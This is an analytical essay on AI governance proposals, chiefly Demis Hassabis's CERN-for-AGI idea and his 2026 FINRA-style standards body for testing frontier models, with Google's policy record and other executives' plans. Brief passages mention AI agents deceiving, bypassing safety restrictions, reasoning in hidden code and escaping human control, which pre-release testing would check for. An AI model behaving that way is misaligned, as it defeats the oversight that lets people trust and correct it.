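This larger idea is also the older one. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis used to imagine "a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center", working only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby likens it to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. The plan suffered, and Hassabis felt double-crossed, when Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at one of its safety meetings and then backed a rival, OpenAI.

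A Manhattan Project is run by one government and keeps its work secret, while CERN is run by many governments and publishes its results. Any rival would have objected that the original plan put a Google subsidiary at the centre, and changing the model to CERN partly answers that objection. Musk has often said that he fears a big corporation controlling AI.

Early in 2025 Hassabis proposed two other bodies to work alongside the laboratory. One, like the IAEA, would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. The other, an umbrella body like the United Nations, would give many countries a say in how AGI is used. In April, DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reported that he was calling for a research hub like CERN and an oversight body like the IAEA to "monitor and control development".

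Pairing a joint AI laboratory with an IAEA-style monitor addresses the main weakness of CERN as a model, which is that CERN had no power over the rival accelerator in Texas. Without a monitor, the laboratory would be one more competitor, and probably a slow one. But a body that controls development would need far more power than the IAEA, which cannot shut down a reactor.

### Paris and London, 2025

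In the same months, Hassabis became more pessimistic about getting governments to agree. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a communiqué that critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. Hassabis told Axios that rules for AI had to be international or nations would compete, and that this seemed "very difficult for the world to do". In 2023 he had taken the IPCC as his model for a first step, but now he cited climate change as a sign that countries were cooperating less. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* noted that he had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate.

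When asked that spring what kept him up at night, Hassabis named international standards and cooperation between countries, companies and researchers in the final steps to AGI, because a system built anywhere can spread everywhere (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*). He thought AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. In London in June, he again called for more cooperation and again called it "difficult", this time blaming "today's geopolitical context" (AFP, 2025, *International agreement on AI 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief*). His view was the same the following April, when he said at another London event that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered more than the commercial race, but that Google DeepMind was "only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories (Fortune, 2026).

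### What each laboratory would ask of Google

Google would give up little by joining a centre for shared safety research. The company would lend researchers, give outsiders access to some of its models, help fund the centre, and publish what it learned about testing and controlling AI. It could keep selling Gemini, its main AI model, and training the next one.

Google already does some of this with one government. In December 2025 it agreed to do joint research with Britain's AI Security Institute, and William Isaac, a director at Google DeepMind, said the researchers would publish their results, as Fortune (2025) reported. The institute also tests Google's models for safety under a voluntary agreement, and Fortune asked whether it could stay objective about a partner. Isaac did not answer directly, but said the partnership was separate from the institute's other dealings with the company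 and concerned future questions, not present models. An international centre that both worked with companies and assessed them would have the same difficulty, and Hassabis's separation of the laboratory from the auditor avoids at least the worst of it.

A joint project to build AGI would require Google to share most of what it competes with. The company designs its own AI chips and puts its models into products with billions of users, including Search, Gmail and Chrome. It would have to contribute leading researchers, chips and secret methods, and its rivals would presumably learn how Gemini works. It would also give up the chance to reach AGI first. In return, it would no longer risk coming second, which would matter a good deal to a company that expects AGI to transform the economy.

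Hassabis could not promise any of this himself, because Google and its parent company, Alphabet, own what he would be giving away. When Google bought DeepMind, he obtained a pledge that its technology would never be used for military purposes. Ten years later the pledge was gone, and Google was selling AI, including DeepMind's, to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, among others. Hassabis told Perrigo that he had not compromised, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and democratic values could no longer be taken for granted. That may be right, but the change shows that a private assurance from a scientist's employer would be a poor foundation for a joint project. Military work would also conflict with CERN's Convention, which rules out work for military requirements, and Hassabis has not said whether a CERN for AGI would do the same.

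The six questions separate the two institutions further. The right-hand column includes the monitor and the umbrella body from early 2025.

| Question | CERN for AI safety, 2023 | CERN for AGI, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Research on making AI safe | The "final steps" to AGI, undefined |
| Who joins? | Scientists working "internationally" | The best scientists, with philosophers, economists and others; no countries named |
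| What powers? | None over companies | To build AGI; a separate body would watch other projects, and an umbrella body would give countries a say in how AGI is used |
| How does it check compliance? | Audits, perhaps, by a later body | Monitoring, by no stated method |
| What happens to violators? | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| First steps and dates? | Reports like the IPCC's; no dates | None |

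### Who pays, who owns the result, and who has to stop

Hassabis does not say in any of these interviews who would pay. Under CERN's rules, the United States would pay the most because it has the largest national income, but it would have one vote, the same as the smallest member. Congress would be unlikely to accept this. Hassabis has spoken of "the tens of billions being spent on training" AI models, which is many times what CERN's members contribute in a year. If companies paid instead, they would expect to own part of what the project produced.

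On the 2024 podcast, Hassabis imagined that countries would cooperate to find provably safe architectures, and that different people and nations could then have their own systems built that way. He did not expect everyone to share a single AGI. The joint project would therefore produce something like a tested design, and whoever built a system from it would own that system.

That answer fits badly with CERN's duty to publish. Hassabis asked in Paris how anyone could stop "bad actors" from turning general-purpose AI to harmful ends once others had released it openly. Publishing a design for AGI would make this problem worse, since anyone with enough computers could build the system without the parts that make it safe. If the laboratory kept the design secret, its member states would have to decide who may see it. China is the obvious difficulty. In January 2026, Hassabis estimated that the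 best Chinese companies were perhaps six months behind the frontier. Including Chinese scientists in a joint project would end the United States' lead, while excluding them would leave the project with an outside competitor from its first day.

Hassabis has not said that private laboratories would have to stop, but his idea requires it. In an interview with the broadcaster Cleo Abram, recorded around March 2026 and transcribed by Versolexis, he guessed that the careful route might take "a decade or even two decades longer", so any company still working at the old speed would reach AGI years before the joint laboratory.

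Hassabis himself has given strong reasons why stopping AI developers would be hard. He declined to sign the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He objected that only the signatories would have stopped and that nobody would have monitored them. He also thought a long moratorium could make matters worse, because chips would keep improving, and by the end a single programmer might have the computing power of a data centre at home.

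The same objection applies to a joint project that takes ten or twenty years longer. If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million after ten years and about $1 million after twenty. Unless governments also limited chips, the inspectorate would eventually have to watch anyone with a million dollars instead of a handful of companies. Hassabis's joint project therefore depends increasingly on its inspectorate, which is the part he has described least.

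It is also unclear when the handover would happen. A joint project for "the final steps" requires somebody to recognize when those steps have begun. Hassabis told Abram that he and his colleagues had expected to need one, two or three more breakthroughs before AI could master language and abstract concepts. An existing design, the transformer, turned out to be enough once developers added some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If the people building the technology misjudged that by several breakthroughs, a treaty that depended on their judgment might come into force too late. Hassabis has not proposed a compute threshold, which would be a cruder trigger but easier to agree on.

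Others have filled in some of these details. *Building CERN for AI*, a report by the think tank CFG, is one example, and it names a Google DeepMind policy researcher in its opening pages. Hassabis's own long policy text, from July 2026, is about a different kind of body.

### The case for doing it together

In a race, a company that finds something strange in a new model has to choose between studying it and keeping to its schedule, knowing that a rival may not stop for the same problem. In a joint laboratory, nobody gains from skipping the study. Hassabis told Abram that in his ideal world the best scientists would make sure they understood each step before taking the next. He thinks this is the sensible way to approach what may be the most transformative technology in history, and few people would defend the opposite approach if they were designing the process from scratch.

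The obvious drawback is delay. If AGI would cure diseases, many people would die of those diseases during ten or twenty more years without it. Hassabis answers that humanity need not wait for AGI to benefit from AI. Developers could meanwhile build many narrow systems, each for one kind of problem. His example is AlphaFold, the program for which he shared a Nobel Prize, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind ran it on nearly all the roughly 200 million proteins known to science and put the results in a free database. By his count, more than three million scientists now use it.

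AlphaFold also suggests how a joint project might share its benefits without abolishing business. The database is free to everyone, while Isomorphic Labs, a company that DeepMind spun out, uses the technology in 18 or 19 drug programmes. Medicine has long divided public research from private products in this way. Still, Google could give away protein structures without hurting a product it sold, which is hardly true of Gemini. Narrow systems would also miss some of what a general one could do, so people would still lose something from delay under this plan, though less.

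Hassabis also gave Abram some arguments for the competitive path. He said that it speeds up progress and gives the public AI only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, which he thinks prepares society better than a sudden arrival of AGI would. He also argued that developers cannot fully understand a system until millions of people have tried to break it, however good their own tests are. A secluded laboratory would lose this public testing in particular. It could recover some of it by releasing weaker models along the way, but it would then need a public service and customers, and would begin to resemble the companies it had replaced.

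### The answer at Davos

Hassabis went furthest at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January. Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause, so that regulation and society could catch up, if the other big AI companies around the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he said. He then described his CERN, where the best minds would do the final steps "in a very rigorous scientific way", and philosophers, social scientists and economists would help work out what people want from AGI.

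But he added that a pause by one company, one nation "or even the West" would be no use unless the whole world agreed "at least on some kind of minimum standards". New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) takes the text from the journalist Robert Wright's newsletter. This condition matches his reasons for not signing the 2023 letter, so his answer was less of a change of mind than it sounded to some of those who applauded it. Minimum standards are also a much smaller step than a joint laboratory, since countries could agree on them and leave every company competing.

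Wright thought it was "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. This is a fair criticism, since a conditional promise requires nothing of Google until the condition is met. The promise could still be useful if it were specific enough for someone to act on. Google might publish the terms on which it would pause, including which companies and countries would have to join, which training runs would stop, for how long, and who would check. A government could then take that offer to the next company. Hassabis's answer included none of these details, although it does make it harder for Google to claim later that a pause would be wrong in principle.

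In a separate Davos discussion, Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" than currently predicted might be good, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone slow down but none will do it alone. That fits the executives' own account of themselves, and it leaves governments responsible for finding a way out. Transformer said the timing was bad. In the same week, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told Davos that the multilateral institutions on which middle-sized countries rely were under threat. When a shortage of memory chips threatened to slow AI down, Hassabis told Semafor, in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast".

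Time was a problem even if governments were willing. CERN took nearly five years to get from the first proposal to a Convention in force, although far less was at stake and there were no rival laboratories to close. A CERN for AGI that began at Davos and took as long would open around the end of 2030. In the Bloomberg interview, Hassabis put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 per cent.

### Running in the race

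One objection to the idea concerns Hassabis himself, who leads one of the companies that would have to stop. A few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told Mallaby "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. At Davos he called the competition perhaps the most intense there had ever been in technology. He described working 100 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, as normal. Google DeepMind is among the leaders of this race, and each advance it makes gives its rivals another reason to hurry.

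Hassabis told Abram that things had not gone the way he had dreamed, and that everyone was now locked into a "ferocious" commercial race, as well as a race between the United States and China. But he said he is "a pragmatic engineer" as well as a scientist, and that "we have to deal with the world as we find it". For him, that means staying at the frontier while trying to be as responsible as possible.

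The argument for this is sound. If Google alone stopped, the other laboratories would carry on, and the field would lose a developer whose head takes the danger seriously, along with any influence he has on the others. Hassabis said at Davos that he was on good terms with nearly all the leaders of the other laboratories and that Google worked closely with Anthropic on safety and security. He treats this cooperation between companies as the fallback if governments fail.

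But every leading developer can make the same argument, and several have. OpenAI said in 2023 that someone would build superintelligence anyway. If each company stays in the race because it thinks the others are less careful, they will all keep going, regardless of which is right. Having to deal with the world as it is explains why Google keeps training models, but not why it has not published terms for a pause or offered a fixed share of its computing power to an international centre for safety research. Google could do either without losing its place among the leading developers.

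*The Infinity Machine* leans towards the view that the race was unavoidable. *Book review* questions this, because the book itself traces the race to quarrels among Americans, above all Musk and Altman, that seem to have had nothing to do with China. The review adds that nuclear treaties show that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now can still cooperate. That precedent supports inspection more than a shared laboratory, since Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their weapons and to ways of checking those limits, but never built the weapons together.

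The Wire, an Indian news site, reviewed the same book and counted the CERN-like body among the failed attempts at governing AI. That is a little harsh, since nobody has tried it, but Hassabis seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. When he finally put a detailed plan in writing in July 2026, he asked for a standards body led by the United States and funded by the industry, and hoped to see it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

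## Hassabis's 2026 standards body and Google's policy record

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis asked the United States to set up a body to test the most capable AI models before release. He again described a race between companies and between countries, and wrote that the technology was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. But his proposal was much more modest than a joint laboratory, since rivals would keep building AGI separately and would only have to submit their models for outside testing before selling them.

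### How the body would work

The body would first decide which models it covers by choosing benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and setting a threshold on each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The rules could apply to any such model from any country, including open models, which anyone can download. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which Hassabis said would likely benefit start-ups and universities.

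At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also test AI agents for deception and attempts to bypass their safety restrictions. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, which include the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, would help with tests related to national security.

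Hassabis also wanted the tests to cover two good practices: putting a digital watermark in AI-generated images and making models write out their reasoning in words people can read. A model that reasons in a private code is much harder to check for deception.

The tests would change often, perhaps every quarter at first, because models soon master any fixed set. The laboratories would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to answer them without making it any safer.

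Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models could be required to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because testing on this scale needs expensive computers and people whom the laboratories would otherwise hire. In the essay, he proposed a board that would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that independent members should form the majority and include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

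### How FINRA works

Hassabis modeled his proposed standards body on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokerage firms, which gets its power from federal law. Since 1938, Congress has allowed associations of brokers to regulate their own members under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. The SEC "essentially farms out oversight to Finra" (Claims Journal, 2026). A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join FINRA and follow its rules.

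FINRA writes rules for brokers, but most of them take effect only after the SEC approves them. Its examiners visit firms and read their records. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA. Member firms fund FINRA through fees, but public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on its board.

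The courts have made the SEC's role more important. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the Constitution limits a private body's use of government power without supervision. An AI standards body that kept models off the American market would face the same challenge unless a federal agency could review its decisions.

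Hassabis wanted his body to be "federally overseen" but did not say by whom. Three days after his essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a proposal that named an overseer. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write the proposal, and the new regulator would report to the SEC. This would copy FINRA closely, but the SEC specializes in securities and has little expertise in biological weapons. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also still privately held in July.

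### What the essay settles and what it leaves open

Hassabis's essay is far more specific than anything he has said about a CERN for AGI.

| Question | What Hassabis specified | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Models above thresholds on a set of benchmarks, open or closed | Which benchmarks, and whether the thresholds rise with the frontier |
| Who joins? | Any developer with a model above the thresholds, from any country | How to reach developers who do not sell in the United States |
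| What powers? | To test models; later, to keep a model that fails off the US market; to coordinate a slowdown | Which agency supervises the body; whether laboratories must obey a slowdown |
| How does it check compliance? | Tests before release, with outside auditors helping | How to find models that developers do not submit |
| What happens to violators? | No access to the US market, once the tests are compulsory | Any other penalty, and any penalty in the voluntary phase |
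| First steps and dates? | The United States founds the body; voluntary review comes first; running by the end of 2026 | The date or test for making review compulsory |

This is the first of Hassabis's proposals to include a penalty and the first to include a date, although the date comes from his Axios interview. Like Altman at the Senate in 2023, he preferred to set the threshold by capability rather than computing power.

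A capability threshold is hard to set because models keep improving. Suppose the body requires tests for any model that scores 80 on a virology exam, and a year later the best models score 95. If the body raises the threshold to 95, a developer can release a model that scores 85 without testing it, even though it is more dangerous than the ones that needed testing the year before. If the threshold stays at 80, more developers cross it every year, and the exemption for start-ups soon protects few of the start-ups that build models. Hassabis wrote that the benchmarks should "keep pace with evolving AI capabilities", which suggests a rising threshold. But he also warned Axios that within 18 months open-source models, which usually lag behind the most capable ones, could carry grave biological and nuclear risks. A fixed threshold would address his concerns better, at least for weapons.

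A second gap is that the review Hassabis described begins only when a release is near. He listed keeping control of AI systems that improve themselves among the problems ahead, but a company can use a model to automate its own research without releasing it. SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, would have required security and a means of shutdown before training began. The standards body could ask for similar measures as "best practices", but under Hassabis's proposal it would only encourage them.

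The slowdown is the least developed part of the proposal. Hassabis did not say who would decide that one was necessary, what evidence would justify it, or what would happen to a laboratory that carried on. Finance has a precedent for setting such a rule in advance. American stock exchanges stop trading for fifteen minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and they stop again at 13 per cent. Everyone knows these figures beforehand, so no committee has to decide during a panic whether to act. The body's own scientists could work out an equivalent for AI, which might be a score on a test of self-improvement, but nobody can yet say with confidence what that score should be.

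### From a world laboratory to an American regulator

The plan would require much less of Google than a CERN for AGI would. Google would keep its chips, researchers and methods, but it would pay part of the body's costs and show each major model to outsiders before release. The 30-day review might not delay Google's releases much. Hassabis has said that the public gets AI three to six months after the laboratories have it, and the review could take place during that time.

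The proposal also needs the consent of only one government, a major practical advantage given that Hassabis had spent more than a year saying how hard international agreement had become. Most of the leading developers are American, and nearly all want to sell in the United States, so a national rule would immediately cover much of frontier AI development.

Hassabis's 2026 proposal was less international than his 2025 one. He called the body "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards" and hoped it would spur other countries towards a consensus on the worst risks. He proposed no meeting, treaty or organisation to achieve this, and did not mention CERN or the IAEA. The standards body would not do the work of the inspectorate or the umbrella body he had proposed in 2025. Its authority would cover only the American market, and other governments would have a say only if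 the US government offered them one.

Hassabis never said that the standards body replaces the CERN idea, and it could be a step towards it. A body that had tested every frontier model for some years would have the staff, the methods and perhaps the trust that a joint laboratory would need. It would also be well placed to recognise "the final steps" to AGI. But a regulator that makes it safer for companies to compete also reduces the pressure on them to stop.

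### Rivals, critics and the question of money

Hassabis told Axios that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, and that the laboratory heads agreed with him "at a high level". OpenAI supported his account on 15 September, when it said that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google and credited Hassabis with it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei took part although he had proposed a stronger, FAA-style agency.

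Others had reached the same model independently. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that he had proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory body in April. The Washington Examiner's endorsement was more surprising, because a year earlier the paper had published a case for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as opaque, unaccountable private organizations that exercise public power. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that the form might suit frontier AI, which changes faster than federal agencies can write rules.

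The most obvious objection is that the laboratories would pay the people who judge them. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asks whether such a body could ever tell the laboratories to stop. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and policy experts compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave high ratings to securities that later collapsed. The experts also warn that the board's independent majority may not stay independent, because members who join to represent the public can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

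The comparison with rating agencies is a little unfair to Hassabis's design. A bank could choose whichever of the three large agencies gave it the most favorable rating, whereas there would be only one standards body. Compulsory fees, like FINRA's, would also prevent a company from withdrawing its funding after a bad result. Neither protection exists in the voluntary phase, because a laboratory could withhold both its fees and its models. The Council on Foreign Relations experts sensibly proposed separating the functions, so that money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" means and the companies' money would pay only for shared testing equipment.

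They raised a problem that FINRA never had. A report on exactly how a model helps to make a pathogen might have to be a state secret, unlike a broker's accounts. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be among the world's best targets for foreign spies. If intelligence agencies took over its work to protect it, other countries and the public would have less reason to trust the results.

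Small developers had a different worry. In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he also wanted guardrails, but that the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Hassabis's exemption addresses part of this complaint, as OpenAI's did in 2023. But the established laboratories would help write the first tests and sit on the board, while a company that had not yet reached the frontier could get a seat only through the open-source representatives.

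Hassabis argued that being tested would bring "significant prestige" through the frontier label, which he told Axios was a nice asset to have. This could help in the voluntary phase, when a young company might want the label to impress customers, but it would not make up for failing the tests.

Passing tests before release matters even more for open models. Hassabis wanted laboratories to fix critical faults found after release. Google can do that with a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Tests before release are therefore the only real chance to catch a dangerous open model. That is a good reason to include open models, but testing is also a heavy burden for developers who give their work away.

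### Why China would take part

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questioned why foreign companies, especially Chinese ones, would submit their models to an American body. The only reason Hassabis gave was access to the American market, which the body would not control in its first phase. China had called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, as an alternative to a US-led one.

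Threatening to cut off market access has worked on reluctant foreign companies before. Chinese firms listed in New York resisted American inspection of their auditors for years, and the Chinese government agreed to it in 2022 after Congress threatened to remove the firms from the exchanges. The threat worked because those firms wanted American investors. A Chinese laboratory that earns most of its money at home and gives its models away has less to lose. The United States could forbid American companies to use an untested Chinese model, but the model would remain available elsewhere, including to anyone who wanted to use it to attack the United States.

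A Chinese developer would also have to give an unreleased model to a body that works with American weapons laboratories. An American developer would be very unlikely to give one to a similar body in Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations experts expected even allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept standards from an industry-funded American body. Separate national bodies that recognised one another's tests would avoid some of these problems, but they would first have to agree on the tests.

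### What Google asked for

Hassabis wrote the essay in his own name, but Google had already adopted its central idea. According to Thomas, Google published a framework for federal AI rules in June 2026 that used FINRA's structure under the name "FARO". By contrast, Hassabis has put forward the CERN idea only as a personal proposal.

It was a considerable change for the company. In June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate for a new licensing agency, Google told the Commerce Department that it did not want a "Department of AI". It wanted a central agency such as NIST to advise the existing regulators of banks, hospitals and other industries. This was closer to IBM's position at the time than to OpenAI's.

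Google had taken a similar position while the EU was drafting the AI Act, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that put AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose models. This has some merit, since a hospital knows more than Google does about how its doctors use a model. But the argument fails for the dangers in Hassabis's essay, because safety shouldn't depend on the user when a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

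Google also criticized the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models before signing it. In February 2025, Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, called a draft a step in the wrong direction. That July he announced that Google would sign, but warned that the AI Act and the code might slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. The AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories in August 2025 and records that Meta declined. It also lists a voluntary agreement that lets CAISI test Google's Gemini models.

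Google was among the companies that wrote to California State Senator Wiener with concerns about SB 1047. Hassabis's compulsory phase would be stricter than that bill, because an outside body would set the tests and a model that failed would be kept off the market. Google could reconcile these positions by saying that it objects to state rules, not strict ones.

Google's March 2025 submission to the White House for the AI Action Plan supports only half of that explanation. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, but it did not ask for compulsory tests in their place. It argued that developers should not be liable for misuse because they often cannot see how customers use their models, and it opposed broad disclosure rules of the kind the EU was considering. It also wrote that AI policy had paid too much attention to risks and too little to the cost of bad regulation.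 A month earlier in Paris, Hassabis had warned that countries were failing to cooperate on those risks.

Internationally, Google wanted American diplomats to promote rules that favour innovation and to resist foreign rules that hold American companies back. Google as a company appears never to have endorsed a CERN for AI or an international inspectorate. The closest it came was probably a July 2023 paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which a Google DeepMind researcher led and the laboratory publicised on its website. The paper examined four possible institutions, including a joint safety project that it likened to CERN and an organisation that would set international standards and might monitor compliance with them. It discussed the difficulties of each and did not commit Google to any of them.

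The events of 2026 probably changed Google's mind about a new regulator more than any argument did. Hassabis told Axios that Washington's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call". After that, AI companies could no longer expect a free hand if there was no standards body. The government might block a release overnight under unpublished rules, and a company with a large model on the way had every reason to prefer a 30-day timetable. This motive does not make the proposal worse, and it makes Google's support more believable.

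### Hassabis's new role

On 5 August, three weeks after the essay, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and kept his post at Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and the development of Gemini, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Alphabet's shares fell by about 5 per cent.

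In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis published their messages to staff. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that the new role would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI, which Pichai called vitally important to humanity. In the same message, Pichai told the laboratory that "we have to accelerate all this work" and must continue to move fast. In July, Hassabis had written that the field was not giving itself enough time.

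The move gives Hassabis more freedom to campaign, because he no longer has to defend both rules and product launches. It also takes him further from the decisions his proposals concern. When he joined Altman and Elon Musk in September in supporting Amodei's call for a slowdown, he no longer set the pace of Gemini's development, and any promise about that pace now has to come from Pichai.

### The body that the companies began to build

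The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but it stalled before the end of the summer for lack of support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

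The three companies decided to go ahead alone. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan for a body that would have no government oversight and would open by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, although the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

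The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors, and spell out how laboratories should carry out their existing promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members thought was too poorly equipped for the job. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

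Without a federal supervisor, the authority would be funded like FINRA but lack the source of FINRA's power. No law would require developers to join, and the authority could not keep a model that failed to meet its standards off the market. Meta, whose chief had opposed the federal version, was not expected to be covered at first. The authority could still be useful, because insurers, large customers and courts might come to treat meeting its standards as evidence that a developer is careful.

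The standards body would find it especially hard to arrange a slowdown, because antitrust law normally treats competitors who agree to hold back a product as a cartel, whatever their reasons. In finance, government supervision protects self-regulation from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could legally fix brokers' commissions because the SEC had power over the rates. Three AI companies that privately agreed to delay their next models would not have that defence, and Gomez's charge would be harder to answer.

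On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary accord with the heads of the AI companies, which he called "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. They promised internal controls and independent audits. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "They're really going to be policing each other." *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that in early December Google also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development that grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles.

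Hassabis had hoped his standards body would be operating before the end of 2026. As of 5 December, there was no public sign that the companies' authority had opened, and the United States still had no federally supervised body like the one he had described.

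## Proposals by Amodei, Suleyman and other executives

Three other heads of AI companies have asked for outside oversight since 2023. Mustafa Suleyman wanted a panel of experts to inform governments, and Elon Musk wanted an observer who could raise the alarm. Dario Amodei first called for an alliance of democracies that would control the supply of AI chips, and by September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

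### Suleyman's panel of experts

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and in 2023 ran a chatbot start-up, Inflection AI. That August he and the political scientist Ian Bremmer published *The AI Power Paradox* in the magazine Foreign Affairs. They argued that AI needed several overlapping institutions. A scientific body like the IPCC would establish the facts and advise governments. The United States and China would agree on limits to their rivalry and borrow methods from arms control to monitor chips and data centres. A "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would respond to crises that AI caused.

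In October, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Suleyman argued for the scientific body alone. He and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote in the Financial Times that governments needed an independent panel of experts to tell them what AI could do and what was likely to come next. The panel would assess evidence and leave decisions to governments, without inspecting laboratories or setting limits for them.

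The IPCC's early history supports the idea. It published its first assessment in 1990, two years after its founding, and governments adopted a climate treaty in 1992. But the IPCC works from published research, while companies hold much of the important evidence about AI, in tests of models they have not released. A panel with no right to see those tests would depend on what the companies chose to show it. Governments also approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, and under the same procedure the US and Chinese governments could bargain over every sentence about their own countries' laboratories.

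Suleyman also made a tougher proposal that autumn, separate from the panel. He told the Financial Times that the United States should let Nvidia sell its AI chips only to buyers who accepted minimum safety standards, such as the voluntary commitments that Inflection and six other companies had made to the White House in July. This would have added a penalty for not accepting the commitments. Like the plan Altman had described in the Senate, it relied on American control of the chip supply.

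The panel would have placed almost no burden on Inflection, which was then assembling 22,000 of Nvidia's best chips to train larger models. Suleyman moved to Microsoft in March 2024 with most of his staff. Microsoft did not share his enthusiasm for using chips as leverage. Semafor noted that Anthropic's support for stronger export controls set it apart from Microsoft and Nvidia. In late 2025 Suleyman said that Microsoft would stop developing any system that threatened to escape human control, but he left that judgement to the company.

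### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. He made his first international proposal in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested that a coalition of democracies should secure the AI supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer other countries the benefits of AI in return for their support. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the creation of the IAEA.

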